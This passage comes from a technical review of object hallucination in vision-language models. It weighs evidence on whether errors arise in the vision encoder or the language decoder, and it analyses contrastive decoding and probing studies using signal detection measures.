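For Llama-3.2, this gives 2 × 0.848 − 1 + 0.184 = 0.880 before the intervention and 2 × 0.846 − 1 + 0.044 = 0.736 after it. The table also gives sensitivity (*d*′) and the criterion (*c*), calculated from the same rates. The signal is a present object, so a higher *c* means a stronger lean towards "no".

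| Model | Absent objects reported (%) | Present objects reported (%) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4 → 4.0 | 84.8 → 78.4 | 2.4 → 2.5 | 0.2 → 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.0 → 3.0 | 82.0 → 80.0 | 2.6 → 2.7 | 0.4 → 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4 → 4.4 | 88.0 → 73.6 | 2.1 → 2.3 | −0.1 → 0.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6 → 5.6 | 92.4 → 78.4 | 2.4 → 2.4 | −0.2 → 0.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5 → 9.0 | 91.5 → 84.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | −0.2 → 0.2 |

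Llama-3.2's rate of reporting objects fell by 14 points, both for absent objects and for present ones. In all five models the criterion moved towards "no", while the changes in sensitivity were small enough to be due to chance. The intervention seems mainly to make the models say "yes" less often.

The controls don't rule out a general lean towards "yes". Weakening the same number of random components didn't reduce hallucination, so the choice of components matters. But the result would be the same if the chosen components pushed every answer towards "yes". Removing the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance, so the models need those components, but this doesn't show that the other pathway does anything more specific than push answers towards "yes".

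Liu and colleagues also applied the intervention to AMBER, another hallucination benchmark. Errors about relations between objects fell by 36 to 47 percent in three models, while errors about attributes changed little in most. They used only AMBER questions whose right answer is "no", so a general shift towards "no" would count as an improvement there too. The uneven results suggest, though, that the shift isn't equally strong for every kind of question.

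They called such a shift over-correction when a competing method caused it. That method steers selected attention heads along directions learned by probes, and its strongest setting lowered InternVL3-8B's correct "yes" rate from 92 to 73 percent. By the calculation above, their own intervention lowered the same model's rate to about 78 percent.

Some of the corrected errors may still have been overrides. Others may have been cases with weak evidence either way, where a lower tendency to say "yes" happened to give the right answer.

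### Looking in the right place

Attention maps show which image patches a model draws on as it answers. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared these maps with boxes people had drawn around the evidence for each answer. The deeper layers gave more attention to the evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the model answered incorrectly.

They conclude that the models had perceived the evidence but failed to use it. However, attention shows only where a model draws information from, not whether that information is accurate. A model may attend to the correct line of a receipt while its visual tokens blur a 3 into an 8. This matters because the four benchmarks in their main experiments mostly require reading text in documents and photographs. Measuring attention to a boxed region also doesn't work for an absent object, such as a missing lamp, because there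 is no region to box.

Their repair turns the attention map into a mask *e*, with values between 0 and 1, and darkens the rest of the picture:

new pixel = (0.5 + 0.5*e*) × old pixel

Across eight models, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 3.6 to 11.1 points. The models received a new picture, which also changed the encoder's output. The gain could come from clearer encoding, with less clutter around the text, as easily as from better use of what the model had already encoded. For the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models, the attention maps came from Qwen2.5-VL for technical reasons, so their gains don't show that their own attention had found the evidence.

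Attention to the image is also a poor sign that an object is there. Wang and colleagues compared the words for real and invented objects in captions from four VLMs. In the middle and later layers, the models attended to the image about equally for both, and more than for words that didn't name objects. But the attended patches differed in content. When the object was real, the logit lens usually decoded them as its name or a related word. For an invented handbag, for example, it decoded them as "bottle".

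In other cases the model encoded the image patches correctly but still invented an object. One model named a microwave while attending to a region that the logit lens decoded as "vent". Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to expectations about the scene, because masking the region didn't remove the invented object. This is closer to an override of the visual evidence, but a correctly encoded vent doesn't rule out a microwave elsewhere in the kitchen.

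Mann and colleagues tested whether the shape of the attention map predicts a correct answer. Across 3,090 questions, correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of separate clusters in the map and −0.012 with how widely the attention was spread. A tightly focused map therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer. These measures don't record whether attention falls on the right object, so they don't contradict the comparison with hand-drawn boxes. Attention still mattered, since masking the 30 percent of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma.

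*Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* does link attention to hallucination, reporting that hallucinations are frequent when visual attention contributes little relative to textual attention. This need not conflict with Wang and colleagues' result, because the contribution of attention depends on the information it transfers as well as on its weight. A model can attend to the image equally when generating two words but get much more useful information from it for one than for the other.

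### Answers without a picture

The no-image tests of *OneScene-Bench* showed that VLMs often answer questions about a picture they haven't been given. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) studied in *Mirage Probes* whether the same behaviour continues when the picture is there. They ran VLMs with and without the image on questions mostly about medical and scientific pictures.

A response to the image counted as "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as "non-mirage-like" if the model responded without the image that it couldn't answer. Linear probes on Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B could partly separate the two groups. On matched pairs of reworded questions about radiology images, probes on the main hidden states were right 75 and 72 percent of the time. The difference was not detectable in the vision encoder or the projector.

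Accuracy rose to 96 or 97 percent when the probe received the difference between the hidden states with and without the image. But the label depends on whether the model declined to answer without the image, so a probe with access to the no-image run may simply be detecting that.

The labels also can't show that the model ignored the picture. If a chest X-ray shows healthy lungs and the question is whether there is pneumonia, a model that examines the image carefully and a model that always says "no" could give the same response. Matching answers show that a prior was available and agreed with the final answer, but not whether the visual tokens contained evidence against that answer.

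Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that two mechanisms produce these responses. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answers as if it had seen it. To separate them, they measure how much the question's wording helps the model find the correct answer *a*:

PHI = log *p*(*a* | question) − log *p*(*a* | "What is the answer?")

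For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, and −0.41 on the radiology questions. With natural logarithms, the wording made the correct answer, on average, about 3.3 times as likely on MMMU-Pro and about a third less likely on the radiology questions. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that the radiology responses therefore depend more on imagined pictures, but they call this a hypothesis and describe their evidence as correlational.

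A low score can also occur because the wording strongly favours a wrong answer, since the index counts only the probability of the correct one. This matters for object hallucination. If the word "lamp" alone makes a model say "yes" about a room without a lamp, the correct answer "no" becomes less likely and the index falls. The error would come entirely from the text, not from an imagined picture.

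## When is the vision encoder really at fault?

Several of the studies discussed so far suggest that the encoder doesn't cause every error. Fu and colleagues even found that VLMs did worse than a direct readout of their own encoders. But encoders do lose information, and the best-known evidence comes from pairs of photographs that CLIP confuses.

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs of visibly different pictures that CLIP encodes as nearly the same vector. They compared CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. They called a pair "CLIP-blind" if the cosine similarity of its two vectors was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They reasoned that CLIP has probably encoded at least one picture in such a pair ambiguously.

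They used these pairs to build MMVP, a benchmark with 150 pairs and 300 simple questions about the details that differ, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so guessing earns 25 percent. People answered 95.7 percent of the questions correctly. Only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25 percent. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP's encoder, scored below it.

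A model that gives the same answer for both pictures gets no credit, so it can score below chance. Nearly identical encodings of the two pictures would cause this, but so would a language prior or a response bias. Tong and colleagues swapped the answer options and changed their labels, and concluded that the failures were visual. Their check can rule out a preference for one option's position or label, but not an expectation about the content.

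They also sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, including orientation, counting and the presence of specific features. On a matching test built from the same material, ten CLIP-style models correctly matched only 7 to 27 percent of the pairs about specific features, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Larger models and more training data helped with just two patterns, colour and general condition. CLIP's scores across the nine patterns correlated above 0.7 with those of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, as one would expect if the VLMs inherit CLIP's weaknesses. With only nine points, though, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. The correlation may also arise because some patterns are hard for any model, whatever its encoder.

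### The same encoder with a different reader

Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or about 0.32, apart, and a later network could amplify that difference if it is consistent. The similarity is also between CLIP's summary vectors, one per picture, whereas LLaVA's decoder receives a vector for every patch.

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP with the Same Vision Encoder*, tested how much this matters. They compared CLIP with three VLMs that use CLIP's image encoder with unchanged weights, and had each model match pictures with captions.

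| Model | MMVP pairs (%) | Left or right, pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.0 | 93.2 |
| Phi-3-V-3.8B | 30.7 | 95.1 |
| LLaMA-3-V-8B | 50.0 | 96.1 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 |

CLIP scores low on MMVP partly because the benchmark consists of pairs that CLIP confuses. The left-or-right test doesn't have that problem, and the encoder clearly retains information there that CLIP's own matching misses. Most of that information is in the patch vectors. When Li, Koh and Du retrained LLaVA with only the summary vector as its visual input, it scored 8.7 percent on the left-or-right pairs, against 68.9 percent for a comparable model with all the patches.

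Encoding failure could explain more of the errors on MMVP, where even LLaMA-3-V missed half the pairs. But LLaMA-3-V scored 19 points higher than Phi-3-V with the same encoder, so at least some of Phi-3-V's errors must arise after encoding.

Later work has tried to improve CLIP itself. *un²CLIP* (2025) uses an image generator to turn CLIP's encoding back into a picture, which helps show which details the encoding kept. A detail missing from the picture may have been lost in the encoding, but the generator can also fail to draw something the encoding contains.

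### Traffic scenes that differ in one fact

Theodoridis and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA to control exactly what changes between pictures. Their scenes differ only in whether a pedestrian or traffic barrel is present, how many there are, which of a truck's indicator lights is on, which side of the road a pedestrian is on, or which way a pedestrian or bicycle is heading. They placed the object at distances from 5 to 50 metres and rendered 500 scenes for each answer at each distance.

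Because the simulator draws every picture from scratch, a probe can't rely on the traces of editing that complicated the results for MissingBench-Verified. The test scenes also came from a different simulated town than the training scenes, so recognising the streets wouldn't help the probe.

The researchers trained linear probes on every layer of six small VLMs, two of which are versions of the same model. The table gives the range of accuracies across the six models at the shortest distance, which was 10 metres for the side of the road and 5 metres for everything else. The encoder probes use the final encoder layer, and the last-position probes use the vector from which the model generates its first word.

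| Fact | Guessing (%) | Encoder probe (%) | Last-position probe (%) | Model's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 50 | 93–100 | 95–100 | 87–100 |
| Barrel present | 50 | 94–99 | 100 | 82–100 |
| Number of pedestrians | 20 | 61–74 | 82–89 | 76–87 |
| Number of barrels | 20 | 74–95 | 96–98 | 74–91 |
| Truck's active indicator | 50 | 53–58 | 89–100 | 50–100 |
| Pedestrian's side of the road | 50 | 63–74 | 98–100 | 63–100 |
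| Pedestrian's heading | 50 | 56–71 | 61–67 | 45–53 |
| Bicycle's heading | 50 | 70–86 | 75–87 | 38–50 |

The encoders represent the presence of a nearby object very well, so most errors about presence at this distance are use failures. VST-SFT, a model fine-tuned for spatial tasks, was right about the barrel in 85 percent of cases, while the probe at its last position was right in every case, including those the model got wrong.

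Some of these errors may arise because a model was marked only on its most likely next word. Theodoridis and colleagues found that variants such as "none" can take probability away from "no". For some models and questions, a simple classifier that was also given the scores of such variants nearly matched the probe. In other cases the scores gave the classifier no useful information, so competition between variants doesn't explain all the failures.

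The bicycles also show a use failure for orientation, which is often cited as a weakness of encoders. The probes recovered the bicycles' heading in 75 to 87 percent of cases from the same position where the models' answers were no better than guessing. The pedestrian's heading is more likely to have been lost, since the probes reached only 61 to 67 percent, but the middle encoder layers of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL still held some information about it. Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that the language model is the main bottleneck for orientation at short distances.

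The researchers place the bottleneck at longer distances in the encoder, where the gap between near and far objects first appears. As distance increases, finer details are lost sooner than the presence of a pedestrian. At 20 metres or more, the encoder retained too little information for the language model to work out which indicator was on, and probe accuracy for a bicycle's heading fell close to chance. Fine-tuning for driving or spatial tasks barely changed these patterns.

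### Do the probes detect the right thing?

The presence probes seem to detect more than some peculiarity of the simulator. The pedestrian probes were right in 82 to 98 percent of cases when the researchers applied them to real street photographs with and without a nearby pedestrian. The directions that the probes learned for pedestrians and barrels also resembled each other in most of the models.

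For the third check, the researchers steered the models along the probes' directions while the models described a scene. This removed the pedestrian or barrel from 94 to 100 percent of the descriptions that had mentioned it. In one example from Ovis2.5, the steered description left out a person crossing the road but kept the red barn and the cornfields. It also changed a stop sign to a yield sign. A general push towards "yes" or "no" couldn't easily produce such a specific change in a free description.

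The similarity between pedestrians and barrels also raises a doubt about what the probe detects. In these pairs, the picture without the pedestrian shows an empty stretch of road, so a probe could succeed by detecting that something is in the road. Detecting that something is there wouldn't be enough to answer a question about a lamp, because a room without a lamp is full of other things. A stricter test would replace the pedestrian with a barrel and ask about the pedestrian.

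### What "not linearly encoded" leaves open

Theodoridis and colleagues note that when they call information absent, they mean only that a linear probe can't decode it. Their main encoder probes take the average of all patch vectors as input, which discards the arrangement of the patches. Suppose one patch shows the front of a bicycle, coded +1, and another shows the back, coded −1. The average is 0 whichever way the bicycle faces, but the order of the patches shows which way it faces.

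They therefore also averaged the left and right parts of the picture separately and gave the probe both results. For the truck's indicator at 5 metres, this raised accuracy from near chance to about 92 percent in Ovis2.5's encoder and about 86 percent in Qwen3-VL's. The language models could also use this information. Over one or two middle layers, the active indicator became readable from the ordinary averages and from the last position.

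Averaging can also exaggerate the effect of distance. At 30 metres, the box around the pedestrian measured 49 by 92 pixels in a 1920 by 1080 picture, or 0.2 percent of its area. An object's area in the picture shrinks with the square of its distance, so the box would cover about 8 percent at 5 metres and less than 0.1 percent at 50. Even if the encoder described the pedestrian's patches equally well at both distances, at 50 metres they would contribute about a hundredth as much to the average as at 5. Probing only those patches would show how much of the decline comes from averaging over the whole picture.

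Some of the apparent loss of information at long distances is probably not the encoder's fault. For pedestrians at 50 metres, the chance-corrected accuracy of Ovis2.5's probes rose by 32 percent between the first and last layers of the language model. The language model can't create information about the pedestrian, so the encoder must have passed on more than the earlier probes could detect. Still, accuracy remained lower at long distances than at short ones even at the last layer, which is consistent with some of the information being permanently lost.

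A failed probe is more informative at the last position of the final layer than in earlier layers. Only a linear map, the output matrix, comes after that point, so information that isn't linearly readable there can't affect the next word. But the failure doesn't show that the encoder was at fault, because the language model may have lost the information along the way.

### False evidence from texture

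An encoder can also supply evidence for an object that isn't there, which is worse than losing evidence. In the lamp example, the visual evidence *e* would then be positive instead of zero or negative.

Xia, Wang and Li (2026), in *SDCD*, argue that this happens because encoders rely on local texture and pay little attention to overall structure. In their example, a pillow with a texture like cat fur led a VLM to report something that wasn't in the picture. To separate texture from structure, they cut pictures into square pieces and shuffled them. Two standard encoders, one of them CLIP's, could still classify or match many of the shuffled pictures.

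Xia and colleagues then asked VLMs about present and absent objects in 1,000 pictures, before and after shuffling. When the object was present, shuffling lowered the score for "yes" close to the score for "no". When the object was absent, shuffling raised the score for "yes" above the score for "no" on average. They conclude that texture drives the false "yes" once structure no longer counteracts it.

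A simpler explanation for the same results is that shuffling may just destroy the evidence, so the model relies only on its prior and its bias. Suppose *e* is +3 for a present object and −3 for an absent one, and that *p* and *b* add up to +1.5. The margins are then +4.5 and −1.5. If shuffling reduces *e* to zero, both become +1.5. "Yes" loses most of its lead for the present object and overtakes "no" for the absent one, without any false evidence from texture. Repeating the questions with a plain grey picture would help distinguish the two explanations. If texture matters, "yes" should be stronger for the shuffled picture than for the grey one.

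Xia and colleagues use the shuffled picture to correct the model's answers. For every possible next word, they compute

new score = (1 + α) × score with the original picture − α × score with the shuffled picture

where α sets the strength of the correction. Words that keep a high score when the structure is gone are penalised. They report fewer hallucinations on several benchmarks, but the method would also work if the simpler explanation is right. With no evidence left in the shuffled picture, its margin is *p* + *b*, and the corrected margin is

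(1 + α)(*e* + *p* + *b*) − α(*p* + *b*) = (1 + α)*e* + *p* + *b*

The correction amplifies the visual evidence and leaves the prior and the bias unchanged. If *e* is −1 and *p* + *b* is 1.5, the original margin is +0.5 and the model wrongly answers "yes". When α is 1, the margin becomes −0.5 and the answer changes to "no". So the method's success can't show that texture caused the error.

There is better evidence that visual tokens can favour an absent object. Che and colleagues removed nonexistent fruit from a description by zeroing three visual tokens, and Wang and colleagues traced about two-thirds of invented objects to ambiguous regions of the picture. Neither result shows that texture was the cause. If the visual tokens can't distinguish the pillow from a cat, the error is an encoding failure, but more attention to the picture could make it worse.

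### How much a decoder can make up for

A model can still answer correctly from weak visual features if its language decoder can improve them. Takishita and colleagues tested this with 567 pictures of animals and people in which annotators had outlined 2,840 parts, such as a cat's ear. They applied the logit lens to the patches of each part and measured how highly the part's name ranked. They then blocked attention between those patches and the rest of the picture, in the encoder, the decoder or both.

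Blocking attention in the decoder alone made little difference, so the encoder normally gathers most of the context. Blocking attention in both caused a large drop in score. The drop was much smaller when only the encoder was blocked, because the decoder gathered the missing context itself. In that case, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 came close to its normal score, while smaller models recovered less.

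The recovery depended on which encoder layers Takishita and colleagues blocked. With attention blocked in the last six of 24 layers, the 13-billion-parameter model recovered almost completely. With the last 18 blocked, it did about as badly as with all 24. Leaving only the first six layers intact therefore brought almost no benefit, which suggests that the middle layers extract something the decoder can't replace. Takishita and colleagues infer instead that the first six layers do this.

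This kind of repair can't restore a detail that no visual token contains. The experiment cut the connections between patches but left the content of each patch available, so the decoder could still combine the pieces. The animals and people also filled at least 20 percent of each picture, so the results provide little evidence about small or distant objects.

Filling in from context can also cause errors when a part is missing. A decoder that recognises an ear partly because it is next to a cat's head might also infer a missing handlebar from the rest of a bicycle. Takishita and colleagues tested only parts that were present, so they don't show whether this happens.

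### What "perception" means in tests of current models

Current models still make most of their simple mistakes on pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models released in 2026 on 544 prompts that people find easy, 58 percent of them with an image. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The five strongest models were right in 96 to 98 percent of single attempts.

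The 18 models gave 5,552 wrong answers, and 73 percent of these were errors of visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31 percent of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23 percent. These shares mostly reflect the weaker models because, by the published error rates, the two weakest produced a third of the wrong answers and the five strongest only 9 percent.

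The strongest models also do worse on prompts with images than on those without. Kelly and colleagues grouped the prompts into families of four close variants and estimated how often a model would get all four right on four attempts each. For the nine best models, the estimates were 83 to 97 percent of families without images and 64 to 89 percent of families with images.

Extra reasoning usually helped much less with vision. The table shows the same strict score at low reasoning effort and at the highest effort tested.

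| Model | Maths and algorithms (%) | Vision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2 → 98.3 | 83.7 → 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57.2 → 96.0 | 84.3 → 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1 → 97.5 | 66.8 → 69.9 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5 → 93.3 | 62.1 → 47.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7 → 83.3 | 58.3 → 62.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9 → 85.3 | 35.9 → 55.7 |

Across all 18 models, the average gain was 1.9 points for counting objects and 28.5 points for text prompts with strict constraints. The gain was 19.6 points for questions about things that didn't happen or don't exist, but there were only three families of these questions, and not all were about pictures.

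"Perception" here covers the whole path from the picture to the answer, so a perception error does not establish that the encoder is at fault. Reasoning cannot recover a detail that the visual tokens lack, but the tokens could also contain the detail and the model fail to use it. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned the causes from the prompt, the reference answer, one wrong response and the image, without access to hidden states. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84 percent of cases, which shows that the labels are fairly consistent but not where in the model the errors arose.

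Other recent benchmarks use "perception" just as broadly. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, it includes judging which way something faces and how objects line up. *HumanSightBench* (2026) includes a picture of a person whose head faces the viewer while the eyes look left. GPT-6 Astra and three other models each answered in all three attempts that the person was looking at the viewer. The encoder may have lost the direction of the eyes, or the models may have inferred eye contact from the direction of the face. *HumanSightBench* cautions that its design doesn't isolate perception as the cause of wrong answers.

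The effect of reasoning doesn't conclusively show whether the encoder is at fault either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 20 points on vision when it reasoned more about the same pictures. Unless the higher setting also changes how the model processes images, its visual tokens must already have contained much of the information it failed to use at low effort. If more reasoning doesn't help, the information may be missing, or the model may have misread the picture at the start and reasoned from that mistake.

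On average, about half of the shortfall in the strict score came from prompts that a model got right on some of six attempts and wrong on others. An encoder normally produces the same output each time for the same picture, so the variation probably arises later. This suggests a use failure, unless the right answers were lucky. A model with only a rough estimate of the number of mugs would also be right sometimes, and 173 of the 303 counting errors were near misses. The one-half figure also covers text prompts, so the share for pictures alone could be different.

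### Where encoding failure is likely

Small size is the clearest risk factor for encoder failure. LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels and divides them into patches 14 pixels wide. If one of the traffic scenes were shrunk to that width, the pedestrian at 50 metres would measure about 5 by 10 pixels, smaller than a single patch. Newer models accept larger pictures, so they reach this limit at a greater distance. Distance matters mainly because it makes objects look smaller. Familiarity may also matter, since the probes detected distant pedestrians better than distant barrels, which are smaller but probably also rarer in training data.

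An encoder can lose fine-grained facts even when the object is large. Two photographs of a dog facing opposite ways have nearly the same content, and training an encoder to match pictures with captions does little to preserve a difference that captions seldom mention. How well the encoder preserves spatial facts varies more. The patch vectors preserve whether one large object is to the left or right of another, but a pedestrian's heading is hard to read from them even at 5 metres. Before blaming the encoder for a spatial error, one should check that the probe had access to the arrangement of the patches.

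When an object is absent, the likelihood of encoder failure depends on how visible the object would have been. If a model reports a floor lamp in a bright room without one, its encoder probably hasn't missed the evidence that the lamp is absent, though a lamp-like shape could have supplied false evidence. Encoder failure is more likely if the question is about a small lamp that could be in a dark corner.

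## Which repairs follow from which diagnosis?

The right repair depends on whether the fault is in the encoder or the language decoder. If the visual tokens don't show whether there is a small lamp in a dark corner of the image, no change to the decoder can supply the answer. A new encoder, however, may make no difference if the tokens already contain that information.

| Fault | Repair it predicts |
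|---|---|
| The encoder misses the evidence | A different encoder, higher resolution or an enlarged crop |
| The projector loses the evidence | A retrained projector or more visual tokens |
| The visual tokens contain false evidence | A better encoder or a clearer picture |
| Attention fails to route the evidence | The question after the image, more attention to the image, or decoder training |
| A language prior outweighs the evidence | Contrastive decoding, neutral wording, steering or decoder training |
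| A response bias swamps the evidence | A constant correction to the yes/no margin, or a reworded question |

A repair can also work when the diagnosis behind it is wrong. Suppose the evidence is −3 and the prior and bias add up to +4.5, so the model wrongly answers "yes". An encoder that strengthened the evidence to −5 would correct the answer, even though the original fault was that the prior and bias overrode the evidence.

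### Changing the visual input

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether the choice of encoder affects which mistakes a VLM makes. Their benchmark pairs true captions with copies into which GPT-4o-mini inserted one error, such as a wrong colour or a nonexistent object. A model fails an item if it assigns the false caption a higher probability. Models with CLIP's encoder made fewer errors about object presence, while models with DINOv2 did better on colours and actions. If the rest of the setup was the same, these differences must originate in the visual features. The test is imperfect because a caption's probability also depends on how natural its wording is.

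Adding or joining the features of several encoders often worked worse than using one. The paper's own system, VisionWeaver, uses CLIP's summary of the picture to set the weight of each of five other encoders. It had the lowest error rate in all ten of the benchmark's categories.

Cropping is an easier way to help an encoder. Cropping a traffic scene to a quarter of its width and enlarging the crop to LLaVA-1.5's resolution would increase the pedestrian at 50 metres from about 5 by 10 pixels to about 20 by 40, enough to span several patches.

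Examining an image crop by crop works better for objects that are present than for absent ones. Confirming that a room has no lamp requires checking every place a lamp could be, and each crop adds another chance of a false "yes". With nine crops and a 5 percent false-alarm rate on each, a model would report a lamp in 37 percent of rooms without one, if the errors were independent.

### How contrastive decoding works

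Xia and colleagues' correction with shuffled pictures is a form of contrastive decoding. This method runs the model twice, once with the original picture and once with a degraded picture or none. It then scores each possible next word as (1 + α) times its score from the first run minus α times its score from the second.

The second run should show what the model would answer from the words alone. If that run contains no visual evidence, the new yes/no margin is again (1 + α)*e* + *p* + *b*. The table applies this formula to the room without a lamp, with α = 1 and invented numbers.

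| What happens in the model | Evidence *e* | Margin with picture | Margin without | New margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strong language prior outweighs the evidence | −3 | +1.5 | +4.5 | −1.5 | no |
| A strong response bias swamps the evidence | −3 | +1.5 | +4.5 | −1.5 | no |
| The encoder never captures the absence | 0 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | yes |
| Attention fails to route the evidence | 0 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | yes |
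| The visual tokens contain false evidence | +1 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +3.5 | yes |

Contrastive decoding can't restore evidence that the encoder never captured, because it multiplies the visual evidence by 1 + α, which leaves zero at zero. It can't repair a routing failure either, even though that is a failure to use evidence, not to capture it. When the visual evidence is false, contrastive decoding raises the probability of the wrong answer.

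The calculation also assumes that the second run is neutral, but a blank or very noisy picture shows no lamp, which may push the model toward "no". Suppose the original picture of the room gives a margin of −0.5 (a correct "no") and the noisy version gives −1.5. The new margin is 2 × (−0.5) + 1.5 = +0.5, so the model now wrongly answers "yes".

### NoLan

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, tested whether the encoder or the decoder causes object hallucination and based a form of contrastive decoding on the result. They took POPE's random questions about MSCOCO photographs and kept those that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly. For each, they used CLIP, whose image encoder LLaVA shares, to compare the photograph with the caption "A photo of a [object]". This comparison correctly classified the object as present or absent in 83.0 percent of cases, with 83.7 percent precision and 98.3 percent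 recall. Ren and colleagues conclude that the encoder can detect the objects in the cases that LLaVA gets wrong.

These figures also imply that about 82 of every 100 errors tested were objects in the picture that LLaVA had said were absent. CLIP found 80 of them. The other 18 were absent objects that LLaVA had reported, and CLIP rejected only about 3 of those. LLaVA's own precision and recall on the full set imply nearly the same split. A test that always answered "present" would have been right about 82 percent of the time, almost as often as CLIP.

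So the result mostly concerns missed objects and can't support a claim about invented ones. It also doesn't show that the encoder fails on absent objects, because CLIP accepted 96 percent of all the objects, and a stricter similarity threshold might have rejected more of the absent ones. An AUROC for the two groups would show how well CLIP's similarity scores separate them.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on false "yes" answers. Linear probes trained on the decoder layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B predicted whether the named object was in the photograph, with an AUROC of 0.96 by layer 8. Among questions the model answered "yes", the probe's estimate separated about 260 wrong answers from 3,453 right ones with an AUROC of 0.89. The hidden states therefore seem to distinguish many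 invented objects from real ones. The figure may be inflated, however, unless the researchers used a grouped split.

Ren and colleagues' second test compared LLaVA's output probabilities with and without the picture. The KL divergence, which measures how much the two distributions differ, averaged 1.20 when the answer was right and 0.46 when it was wrong. They take the smaller difference on wrong answers as a sign that language priors dominate, but an encoding failure would also make the two distributions similar.

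The same is true of uncertain answers in general. LLaVA's published precision and recall imply that it answered "yes" to about 48 percent of the questions when it was not given the picture. If its text-only probabilities are close to even, any uncertain answer will have similar probabilities, whatever caused the uncertainty.

The repair subtracts the text-only scores. NoLan-Base sets α to 1, and NoLan-Plus adjusts it for each word:

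α = 0.8 × (tanh(1/γ) + 1)

Here γ is the average of the KL divergences in both directions between the outputs with and without the picture, so the correction is stronger when the two outputs are similar. The adjustment is small in practice, with α about 1.45 at the average divergence for right answers and about 1.59 at the average for wrong answers.

On POPE's MSCOCO photographs, NoLan-Plus raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 83.3 to 87.1 percent on the random set, from 81.9 to 85.8 on the popular set and from 79.0 to 83.8 on the adversarial set. The largest gain for any model and set was 8.4 points. On MMHal-Bench, which has 96 open questions, the share of answers that contained a hallucination fell from 76 to 68 percent.

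### Treating both faults at once

Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Closely*, argue that hallucinations come from both components. They edited a street scene to shrink a car while keeping a person the same size. The model's score for "car" fell almost in proportion to the car's area, while the score for "person" barely changed. When they then replaced the opening words "In this picture," with "On the road,", the score for "car" rose sharply, even when the picture was blank.

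The second result is good evidence of a language prior. The first is weaker evidence about the encoder, because an output score also depends on everything after the encoder. Both results come from a single example.

Hallucination Disentangled Decoding has one step for each fault. A segmentation program splits the picture into two images, one with the largest segments and one with the rest. The model answers the question for each image, and the method keeps the one whose output differs more from the output for a blank picture. It then mixes the model's scores for that image with the scores for the full picture and subtracts the scores for the blank one.

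With greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable word, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's MSCOCO questions rose from 88.7 to 90.1 percent on the random set and from 81.1 to 83.3 percent on the adversarial set. But Ma and colleagues explain in an appendix that the visual step has almost no effect when the object is absent. Neither half of the picture contains the object, so both give outputs like the blank picture's, and the weight of the added scores falls to nearly zero. For the missing lamp, the method therefore reduces to subtracting the blank picture's outputs.

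In a POPE test with sampling, where the model picks words at random according to their probabilities, the share of "yes" answers also rose, from 39.7 percent to between 44.6 and 51.7 percent, depending on the strength of the subtraction. At the most accurate setting, the model reported 88.5 percent of present objects, compared with 73.0 percent without the repair, but it also reported 9.9 percent of absent objects, compared with 6.4 percent. The rates for present and absent objects are calculated from the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers.

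### Better discrimination or a different threshold?

The signal detection measures show whether a repair improves sensitivity or only moves the threshold. The next table gives them for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's random MSCOCO set. As before, a positive *c* means a lean towards "no". All values are calculated from published accuracy, precision, recall or "yes" rates.

| Decoding | Present objects reported (%) | Absent objects reported (%) | *d*′ | *c* |
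|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 72.8 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Sampling with NoLan-Plus | 76.1 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Sampling with Disentangled Decoding | 88.5 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Greedy | 76.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Greedy with visual contrastive decoding | 85.0 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Greedy, "yes" whenever the two answers are close | 83.8 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

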